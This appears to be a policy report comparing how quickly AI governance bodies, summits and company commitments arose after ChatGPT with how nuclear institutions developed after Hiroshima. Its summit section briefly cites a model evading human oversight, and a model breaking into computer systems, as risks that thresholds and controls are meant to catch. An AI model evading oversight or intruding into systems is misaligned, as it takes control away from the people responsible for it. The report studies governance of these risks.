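# Is AI Governance Being Built Faster Than Nuclear Governance Was? Comparing 2023–2026 with the Years After 1945

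## The question and what a fair comparison needs

AI governance consists of the laws, public bodies, international agreements and promises through which governments and companies try to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence. Nuclear governance consists of the agencies, treaties and inspections that states built up after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Comparisons between the two became common in 2023. That May, TIME reported, the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war as a global priority. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, both proposed an AI agency resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that nobody diverts it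 to weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI.

Most of those works concern lessons about strategy or the design of institutions. Timing is a narrower subject, and it raises two easily confused questions. One is whether AI institutions are appearing sooner than nuclear ones did, and the other is whether they are appearing soon enough.

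To find out whether AI institutions are being built sooner than nuclear ones were, a historian picks a starting event for each technology, counts the years until each institution appeared (the founding lag), and compares the two counts. To find out whether they are being built soon enough, the historian compares when an institution gains the power to prevent a harm with when that harm becomes possible. The second comparison uses no nuclear dates, so an AI agency could have a founding lag ten years shorter than its nuclear equivalent's and still come too late to prevent the harm.

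Matching the pace of nuclear governance would also prove little about safety. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but we cannot tell how much of that was luck, because we cannot rerun the Cold War with slower or faster institutions. States also compromised on the non-proliferation regime. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that they built it from the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

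### One institute, two answers

Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, shows how different measures of speed can give different answers. The prime minister launched it in November 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described that release as a "Sputnik moment" and gave the institute the job of testing advanced models and researching their risks. Judged only by the time between ChatGPT's release and the institute's launch, this was a quick response.

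Under the same paper, the institute was "not a regulator", had no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and exchanged information with companies voluntarily. Three years later the legal position was much the same. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of any statutory power to see models before release or to halt their deployment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) describes how this weakness had already affected the institute in September, when the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, but it had no legal power to insist on it.

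Cavanaugh and Camilleri still credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) concluded that the British, American and Japanese institutes benefited from having no regulatory powers, which spared them bureaucracy and political fights. If that's right, the institutes' speed comes partly from their lack of power, and a short founding lag partly reflects how little a body can do.

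On 19 October 2026 the British government sought stronger powers by tabling an amendment to a cyber security bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* indicates that, even with the amendment in the bill, secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would have to follow. Any power to compel a developer to open its models will therefore come later than the institute's founding.

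### What frontier AI is and who makes it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models rather than programming them rule by rule. During training, a program processes enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. A single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

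Private companies make these models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Commons committee notes that firms headquartered in the United States or China develop most of the advanced ones. Smith points out that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own, which is one reason its institute depends so heavily on foreign goodwill.

The definition of frontier AI is disputed. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reviews the competing criteria, including the view that the term is hype, and concludes that no agreed definition exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability but sets no fixed threshold. Lawmakers have tended to prefer numerical thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered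 AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best known. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26.

A numerical threshold is easy to apply in law, but it goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that the size of the initial training run has become a poorer guide to what a model can do, because developers now get much of a model's ability from later stages of training and from letting it compute for longer when it answers. This matters for any comparison with nuclear institutions, because AI can change while the law governing it stays the same, whereas plutonium was the same substance in 1970 as in 1945.

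### Why uranium and plutonium gave governments a handle

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus breaks apart and releases energy and usually two or three more neutrons. These can split further nuclei. In a large and dense enough mass, this chain reaction grows into an explosion within about a millionth of a second. Physicists call material that can sustain such a chain reaction fissile.

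Fissile material is very hard to get. Uranium-235 makes up less than one percent of natural uranium and behaves almost identically to the rest in chemical reactions, so separating it takes large, specialised plants. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so states have to make it from uranium in a reactor and then extract it from the intensely radioactive fuel at a chemical plant. A state without these facilities cannot build a bomb, however well it understands the physics. Governments could therefore control the weapon by controlling mines, plants and reactors, and inspectors could weigh and count the material that passed through them. The IAEA's system of accounting and inspections, called safeguards, depends on being able to track material in this way.

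AI has no exact equivalent. The nearest is the advanced computer chip, which developers need in vast numbers for training and only a few firms can make. Lawfare describes proposals for an international body that would monitor chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium. According to Hatz, even proponents of chip control concede that chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and that a model can spread once somebody releases its weights, which has no direct nuclear parallel. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing rules rely on computing-power figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

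### A research body, a regulator, a treaty and a promise

News reports tend to call very different things AI governance. An AI safety institute, for example, is usually a research body that tests models, publishes methods and advises ministers. A company that declines to cooperate with it breaks no law.

A regulator has binding authority, meaning legal power to demand information, inspect, license, stop an activity or punish. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, is a regulator. The EU's AI Office is the closest large AI example because it enforces a statute. When negotiators agreed on that statute in December 2023, TIME reported a maximum fine of 7% of a company's global revenue.

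A treaty binds states under international law, but it may not provide for anyone to check compliance. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) relies on IAEA safeguards, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in all other post-war arms control. This report therefore compares AI governance with the best-inspected field in the history of arms control, although nuclear governance took decades to reach that level of inspection.

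A promise, or voluntary commitment, is a public undertaking that no law enforces. Companies made promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and 28 countries did so in the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit. Promises can change behaviour, but whoever makes one also decides how far to keep it. Researchers found that many of the safety policies companies described for the Bletchley summit fell short of the practices the British government had just recommended. According to TIME, none of the companies let safety testers check the data behind their models.

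### The steps of the comparison

Some specialists would reject the comparison because the technologies are too different. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued against modeling an AI agency on the IAEA. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that the nuclear frame inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. These are good objections to copying the IAEA, but they have less force against comparing speeds, which doesn't involve adopting any institution's design. Hatz argues that differences between the two fields can themselves be instructive.

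Several of the differences that critics cite, such as the pace of AI progress and the role of private firms, affect how long an institution takes to build and how much a year of delay matters, so a fair comparison has to account for them. Hatz also relays warnings from historians of the period that there is only one nuclear case and that the surviving record of it may be biased. The procedure below cannot solve either problem, but it makes each choice visible so that a reader who disagrees with one can see what would change.

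1. List the events on both sides, sorting them into research bodies, regulators, treaties and promises, and include the failures. Otherwise every AI announcement ends up competing with only the few nuclear institutions that lasted long enough to become famous.

2. Fix the start date for each technology before counting any years. The IAEA came about 12 years after Hiroshima but more than 18 after the discovery of fission, and an author who is free to choose between those clocks at the end can produce whichever answer he or she prefers.

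3. Score what each institution can legally compel, using the powers that make up binding authority. The error to avoid is treating a body that may ask for a model as the equal of one that may order a company to hand it over.

4. Measure the delay against the growth of the technology as well as in years, which gives capability-relative speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, and at that rate a 12-year wait would span 24 doublings, or growth of some 17 million times. Computing power is only a rough stand-in for danger, but leaving growth out altogether assumes that a year of delay costs the same in both cases.

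5. Allow for who owns the technology. In the 1940s, as RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023) recalls, the US government kept nuclear technology under tight control and almost entirely for military use, whereas companies own frontier AI. Without this step, lawmakers get credit or blame for control that really came with ownership.

6. Allow for how many countries are acting at once. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies resembling the British institute in ten other countries, and a bare tally could mistake many small offices for one strong one, or one country's law for worldwide coverage.

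7. Check whether each institution has kept its purpose. Some bodies have a dual mandate, a duty both to promote a technology and to regulate it, and others show promotional drift, in which work on limiting dangers gives way to work on advancing the technology. The mistake here would be to count a body as protection from its founding day onwards when it has since become something else.

8. Only then judge, and judge "sooner?" and "soon enough?" separately. The hope that quick institution-building is a reason for optimism about AI depends on the link between them, and the error would be to assume that link because the founding dates look good.

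## Listing the nuclear institutions, 1945–1972

In the first year after Hiroshima, the United States passed a law on atomic energy, and the United Nations began talks on putting the bomb under international control. The talks failed, and most of what people now call nuclear governance dates from 1957 or later. The lags in the table below run from the bombing on 6 August 1945. Most entries have two dates, because governments usually agree to a measure months or years before it takes effect.

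| Entry | Kind | Agreed, signed or announced | Lag | In force or at work | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Atomic Energy Commission | Negotiating body (failed) | 24 January 1946 | 171 days | 14 June 1946 | 312 days |
| Acheson–Lilienthal report | Proposal | 17 March 1946 | 223 days | Never | – |
| Baruch Plan | Proposal (failed) | 14 June 1946 | 312 days | Never | – |
| US Atomic Energy Act | National law and agency | 1 August 1946 | 360 days | 1 January 1947 | 1.4 years |
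| Deadlock at the UN | End of talks | 29 July 1949 | 4.0 years | – | – |
| Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech | Proposal | 8 December 1953 | 8.3 years | – | – |
| IAEA | International agency | 26 October 1956 | 11.2 years | 29 July 1957 | 12.0 years |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Promise | 22 August 1958 | 13.0 years | 31 October 1958 | 13.2 years |
| Washington–Moscow hotline | Two-state agreement | 20 June 1963 | 17.9 years | 30 August 1963 | 18.1 years |
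| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Treaty | 5 August 1963 | 18.0 years | 10 October 1963 | 18.2 years |
| NPT | Treaty | 1 July 1968 | 22.9 years | 5 March 1970 | 24.6 years |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty | Two-state agreements | 26 May 1972 | 26.8 years | 3 October 1972 | 27.2 years |

Only two of these twelve entries produced organisations that survived into the 1970s: the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which the 1946 Act created, and the IAEA. The United States passed its national law within a year. The ambitious international plan had failed within four years, and the IAEA took another eight to arrive. During those eight years, the Soviet Union and Britain tested their first atomic bombs and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

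### A UN commission in 171 days and a US law in 360

The UN General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*. It asked the commission for proposals on sharing basic science, limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses, removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, and designing inspections to protect compliant states from violators. Of the Assembly's 51 members, 47 voted in favour and none against.

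Governments could agree so quickly because they had put off the hardest question and given the Commission power only to make recommendations. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says the Soviet Union accepted the American proposal for the Commission in December 1945 with one change, that it should answer to the Security Council on matters of security. The Soviet Union had a veto there, while a majority in the General Assembly leaned towards the United States. The resolution required the Commission to work "with the utmost despatch", but its members did not meet until June, nearly five months later.

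The American law also started quickly and then met opposition. President Harry Truman asked Congress for legislation in October 1945, and the army supported the first bill, May–Johnson. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress and eventually Truman rejected it because it gave the military too much power, an objection that the scientists who had built the bomb pressed hard. Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill put a civilian commission, the AEC, in charge. It passed the Senate on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The Department of Energy's *August 1, 1946* records that the AEC took over the wartime project's plants and laboratories on 1 January 1947.

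The law was contested and an earlier draft had failed, but it still took less than a year. Congress needed no foreign government's consent, and someone had to run the plants the army had built. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that moving quickly at home hurt the push for international control. Scientists who favoured such control spent much of 1946 lobbying on the domestic bill instead, and Republicans who sided with the military on that bill also tended to side with it against international control.

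### From the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

While Congress argued, the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out an American position for the UN. The committee relied on five consultants, chaired by the public administrator David Lilienthal, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as the leading physicist. The consultants believed inspection alone would not work, because a government running its own uranium plants could always divert some of the output. They therefore proposed taking the dangerous activities away from governments.

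The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and weapons-capable plants. Countries could run power reactors on fuel from the Authority, subject to its licences and inspections. The Authority would spread its own facilities across several countries so that no one country would hold them all if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of a phased transition.

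Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier with standing in Congress, to present this plan. Baruch kept the outline but changed some important parts. He left most mining and refining to private industry, made a survey of Soviet resources an early step, and insisted that violators face swift punishment that no country could veto. According to the Department of Energy's history, the original report had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

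Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), reporting from the UN that day, called it "a historic agreement on major principles". But the Soviet Union could block Baruch's plan in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

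### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined: there were several causes, and removing any one of them would probably not have saved the plan.

One cause was the order of the steps. Any agreement had to proceed in stages, and each stage favoured one side. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and its facilities early, while the United States would keep its bombs until late and could leave with the information it had gained. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made this criticism. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium supplies, and that the plan required it to show both at the start.

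Any inspection system open enough to assure the United States that the Soviet Union had no secret programme would also have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to American bomber crews. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine an arrangement that would have given one side enough information without seeming to threaten the other's existence.

Support in Washington was also weak. By Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the administration had given up hope by the middle of 1946 and kept talking for propaganda purposes. A Financial Times opinion piece, *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, calls the American offer "unprecedented and noble", which may fit the consultants who wrote the first version better than the administration. Many officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for a long time. General Leslie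 Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, claimed in May 1945 that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four.

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. But in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with its own inspection bodies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, in which the historian David Holloway examines cables from Stalin's papers. Holloway doesn't think this meant a deal was near. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether, and Stalin had good reason to offer a respectable alternative while his programme caught up. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman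 wouldn't either.

The negotiators spent much of their energy on the veto, which Zaidi and Dafoe regard as nearly irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could decide whether to go to war regardless of the Security Council's voting rules. Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have helped. They think success would have needed very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military equality between the two powers. Nobody can test this claim, and they acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. But the limited evidence from private conversations supports them. The Department of Energy cites a Soviet diplomat who told one of Baruch's aides in October 1946 that his country wanted to pursue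 its own policies without outside control.

The plan was not late. Baruch presented it 312 days after Hiroshima, more than three years before the first Soviet test. If there was a better moment, it may have been before the bomb existed. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to open talks with Moscow about the bomb, but they mainly worried that he might leak secrets.

### The UN talks wind down

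The Commission kept meeting and produced a second report in 1947. Time magazine reported that by the spring of 1948 the majority was ready to suspend negotiations and blamed the Soviet Union. The General Assembly approved the majority's plan that November, but this changed nothing because the Soviet Union still rejected it.

On 29 July 1949 the Commission passed two resolutions, both included in the United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949). In one, members concluded that the differences were "irreconcilable at the Commission level" and that more discussion there would only harden them. In the other, they declined to keep discussing Soviet proposals that the UN had already rejected. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb a month later, on 29 August.

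The Commission still formally existed until January 1952, when the General Assembly dissolved it and passed its work to a new Disarmament Commission. The United Nations' *Political and Security Questions* reproduces the resolution. The Department of Energy considers the Baruch Plan to have failed by early 1947, but the table uses July 1949 because the negotiators themselves gave up then.

### The later agreements and what held them up

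President Dwight Eisenhower restarted the effort in December 1953 with a smaller proposal. His "Atoms for Peace" speech called for an agency to spread civilian nuclear technology while keeping it out of weapons. According to RWTH Aachen's account, besides preventing proliferation, he wanted to make nuclear technology respectable despite its dangers and to draw attention from military to peaceful uses of the atom. Creating the IAEA then took more than three and a half years, partly because the Soviet Union at first refused to discuss an agency until states renounced the use of nuclear weapons.

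Under the 1958 moratorium, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each promised to stop testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. It came 13 years after Hiroshima because all three wanted to keep testing new weapons, until years of public alarm about radioactive fallout pushed them to pause together. The Soviet Union had stopped on its own in March 1958 but resumed testing that autumn after the United States and Britain carried on. No treaty made the joint promises binding, and the Soviet Union abandoned them in September 1961.

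The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within weeks of the hotline agreement and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had argued for nearly five years about inspections for underground explosions, and they reached agreement by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

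The NPT took until 1968 because the two superpowers began serious negotiations only in 1965, when, according to the magazine Asterisk, they expected a wave of new nuclear states. President John F. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear capability by the 1970s, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The treaty took another 20 months to enter into force because the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had to ratify it first.

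SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the two leaders signed the same day, limited defences against such missiles. The United States had proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers in January 1964, but the Soviet Union, which was then far behind, rejected it. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in missiles and was ready to talk, but its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks by more than a year. The campaign group ControlAI points out in *Cold War to Code War* that the SALT agreements did little to reduce existing arsenals, though they prepared the way for later treaties that did reduce them. As the next round approached, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* offered the failure of 1946 as a lesson for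 the negotiators.

These agreements required much less than Baruch had proposed. The IAEA left military programmes alone, the hotline restricted nothing, and the test ban allowed testing to continue underground. The NPT let the existing nuclear states keep their weapons. They promised to negotiate disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline. Governments spent part of the long delay lowering their aims to something that rivals would accept, and the founding lag doesn't separate that time from simple slowness.

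### Which date counts

The IAEA's lag depends heavily on which event marks its founding.

| Rule | Date | Lag from Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| A president proposes it | 8 December 1953 | 8.3 years |
| Twelve governments agree on a draft | 18 April 1956 | 10.7 years |
| A conference approves the text | 23 October 1956 | 11.2 years |
| States sign it | 26 October 1956 | 11.2 years |
| It enters into force | 29 July 1957 | 12.0 years |

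The April date comes from the State Department's *Working Level Meeting on the Draft Statute* (1956), and the dates of approval and entry into force come from the IAEA's *Statute* page. Bechhoefer and Stein's *Atoms for Peace* (1957) counts seventy signatories in October 1956. World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017) reports that the agency came into being in July 1957, after 26 states had ratified the statute.

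Counting proposals would widen the range further. Goldschmidt (1977), in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, treats the failed talks of 1946–48 as part of the agency's prehistory. If the first official proposal for an international atomic authority, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, counts as the start, the lag falls to 223 days.

Entry into force is the best single date to use, because before then a treaty's main obligations bind nobody and an agency has no legal existence. Where a resolution or a minister's decision creates a body directly, without ratification, the date of that decision is the equivalent. The signature date is useful as a second figure. Proposals should be compared only with other proposals. A speech announcing a new AI body is the counterpart of Eisenhower's 1953 speech proposing the IAEA, and comparing it with the agency's creation in 1957 would wrongly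 give AI governance a lead of almost four years.

The US Atomic Energy Act became law on day 360, but the AEC didn't take charge of anything until day 513, so "within a year" is true only of the law. Entry into force can also come well before an institution has much effect. *Asterisk* likens the early NPT to a white picket fence, since France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed outside it. It argues that the wider regime took three decades and several shocks to become strong.

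### Whether failures count

Counting the UN Atomic Energy Commission puts the first international nuclear institution at 171 days; leaving it out would make the IAEA the first, at 12 years. This choice affects the result far more than any choice about signature or ratification.

The nuclear list includes the UN Atomic Energy Commission, although there is a reasonable case for omitting it because it produced no agreement and restrained nobody. Without it, the list would include only institutions that lasted, whereas most AI bodies are too young for anyone to know which will last. A historian writing at the end of 1946 might fairly have cited the commission, its ten-to-nothing vote and a new American law as evidence that governments were moving fast.

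The Commission therefore belongs on the list as evidence of how soon governments tried, but it should not be counted when measuring how soon they had a working system. Its members gave up three and a half years after the General Assembly created it. Britain's AI institute, the oldest of its kind, turned three in November 2026.

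## Listing the AI institutes, summits and promises, 2023–2026

Within a year of ChatGPT's release, seven companies had made safety promises at the White House, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI risks, and Britain had opened an institute to test advanced models. None of these steps created a legal duty. The table below lists them and later non-binding ones, up to early December 2026. It excludes laws, which need a separate list.

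The lags are counted from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, though this start date is provisional because other events could also serve as the starting point. The two date columns follow the same rule as the nuclear table, but no parliament had to ratify any of these measures. For a body, the second date is therefore the day it opened, met or got its leadership. For a promise, it is the earliest date by which the signers promised to do something, and a dash means they set no date.

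| Entry | Kind | Agreed, signed or announced | Lag | In force or at work | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Foundation Model Taskforce | Research body | 24 April 2023 | 145 days | 18 June 2023 | 200 days |
| White House commitments | Company promise | 21 July 2023 | 233 days | 21 July 2023 | 233 days |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Research body | 26 October 2023 | 330 days | 2 November 2023 | 337 days |
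| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | State promise | 30 October 2023 | 334 days | – | – |
| Bletchley Declaration | State promise | 1 November 2023 | 336 days | – | – |
| US AI Safety Institute | Research body | 1 November 2023 | 336 days | 7 February 2024 | 1.2 years |
| Seoul Declaration | State promise | 21 May 2024 | 1.5 years | – | – |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Company promise | 21 May 2024 | 1.5 years | 10 February 2025 | 2.2 years |
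| Paris summit statement | State promise | 11 February 2025 | 2.2 years | – | – |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Advisory body | 26 August 2025 | 2.7 years | 12 February 2026 | 3.2 years |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Forum | 26 August 2025 | 2.7 years | July 2026 (as scheduled) | 3.6 years |
| New Delhi summit declaration | State promise | 21 February 2026 | 3.2 years | – | – |
| White House Accord | Company promise | 29 September 2026 | 3.8 years | 31 December 2026 (due) | 4.1 years |
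| Paris Call | State and company promise | 9 November 2026 | 3.9 years | – | – |
| Guterres's call for a global framework | Proposal | 23 November 2026 | 4.0 years | – | – |

Nine of the fifteen entries are promises, while the nuclear table has only one, the test moratorium of 1958. Much of AI's apparent lead therefore comes from a kind of measure that governments rarely used for nuclear weapons.

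### Two institutes in one week

The British institute began as a taskforce. In April 2023 the government set aside £100 million for the taskforce, which was to build British expertise in large AI models and their safety, and in June it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on 26 October that Britain would set up a safety institute, and he launched it a week later at Bletchley. Hogarth remained chair, and the institute had the taskforce's researchers and money from its first day.

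The American institute started with much less. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced it in London on 1 November 2023, two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement laboratory that doesn't regulate companies. The government has since renamed it twice, so this report calls it the US AI centre. It got its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, 98 days after the announcement. About six months later, in August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to let it test their models.

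| Step | British institute | Lag | US AI centre | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government announces it | 26 October 2023 | 330 days | 1 November 2023 | 336 days |
| It opens or gets a director | 2 November 2023 | 337 days | 7 February 2024 | 1.2 years |
| It publishes its first model tests | 20 May 2024 | 1.5 years | 19 November 2024 | 2.0 years |

Britain and the United States announced their AI institutes six days apart, but the institutes published their first tests six months apart, and the American institute did its tests jointly with the British one. Dating both institutes to "November 2023" leaves out that difference.

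The table gives no legal founding date for either institute because neither was created by an act of Parliament or Congress. The closest nuclear parallel is the AEC. Britain's institute opened on day 337, about three weeks sooner than Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, on day 360. But British ministers created the institute by an administrative decision and could close it the same way, whereas Truman would have needed Congress to abolish the AEC.

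### Four summits and their declarations

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments including those of the United States and China accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, through misuse or by accident. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to study the risks together and to meet again, but set no limits on any model. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, backed testing new models before release. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose team published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

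South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration, which listed innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a more specific statement the next day. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign. The signatories wanted to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon and evading human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

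The statement from that summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, contains no thresholds. It calls for open, inclusive and trustworthy AI, and much of it deals with access for poorer countries, energy use and jobs. About sixty countries signed it, including China and India. Britain, which had hosted the first summit at Bletchley fifteen months earlier, refused to sign, as did the United States. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

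At India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration. It is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI: access to computing power and tools, training for workers, scientific cooperation and energy efficiency. Every initiative in it is voluntary. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

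The nuclear list has no comparable series. The members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission argued over a single plan, which one country could block. Each AI summit host has instead drafted a new text around its own priorities. This makes it easier to agree on a declaration, but unfinished work, such as the Seoul thresholds, can be dropped from one summit to the next.

### The company promises of 2023 and 2024

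On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts test models for dangers before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. Eight more companies joined in September.

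The White House said the companies would begin immediately, so both dates in the table are the same. The companies gave no deadline for finishing anything. They intended the promises to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

The Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies published a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023. The code is named after Hiroshima, where the leaders had begun the work at their summit in May. It lists eleven actions, such as looking for risks throughout a model's life, reporting its capabilities and limits, and investing in security. The seven governments and the EU endorsed the code and urged companies to follow it, but set no deadline. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report voluntarily on their compliance through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

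Companies promised more in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Several are based outside the United States, including Zhipu, which is Chinese. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework setting out its own threshold for intolerable risk and how it would keep its models' risks below it. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that threshold.

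These commitments required companies to produce frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, and some missed the deadline. The promise came a year and a half after ChatGPT's release if dated by its signing, or 2.2 years after if dated by the frameworks' deadline.

### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use it instead of the older term (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk.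 Some lists of signers give Musk's company as xAI and others as SpaceX, because xAI, which he founded, is now part of SpaceX.

The accord is one page long and describes four layers of checks. Each company is to put controls on its models, have internal auditors report on them, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and form a board committee to review the reports. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should monitor both a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. One aim is to stop models from breaking into computer systems.

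Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The signers wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

According to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and sent a draft to the other executives before they met Trump for lunch. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

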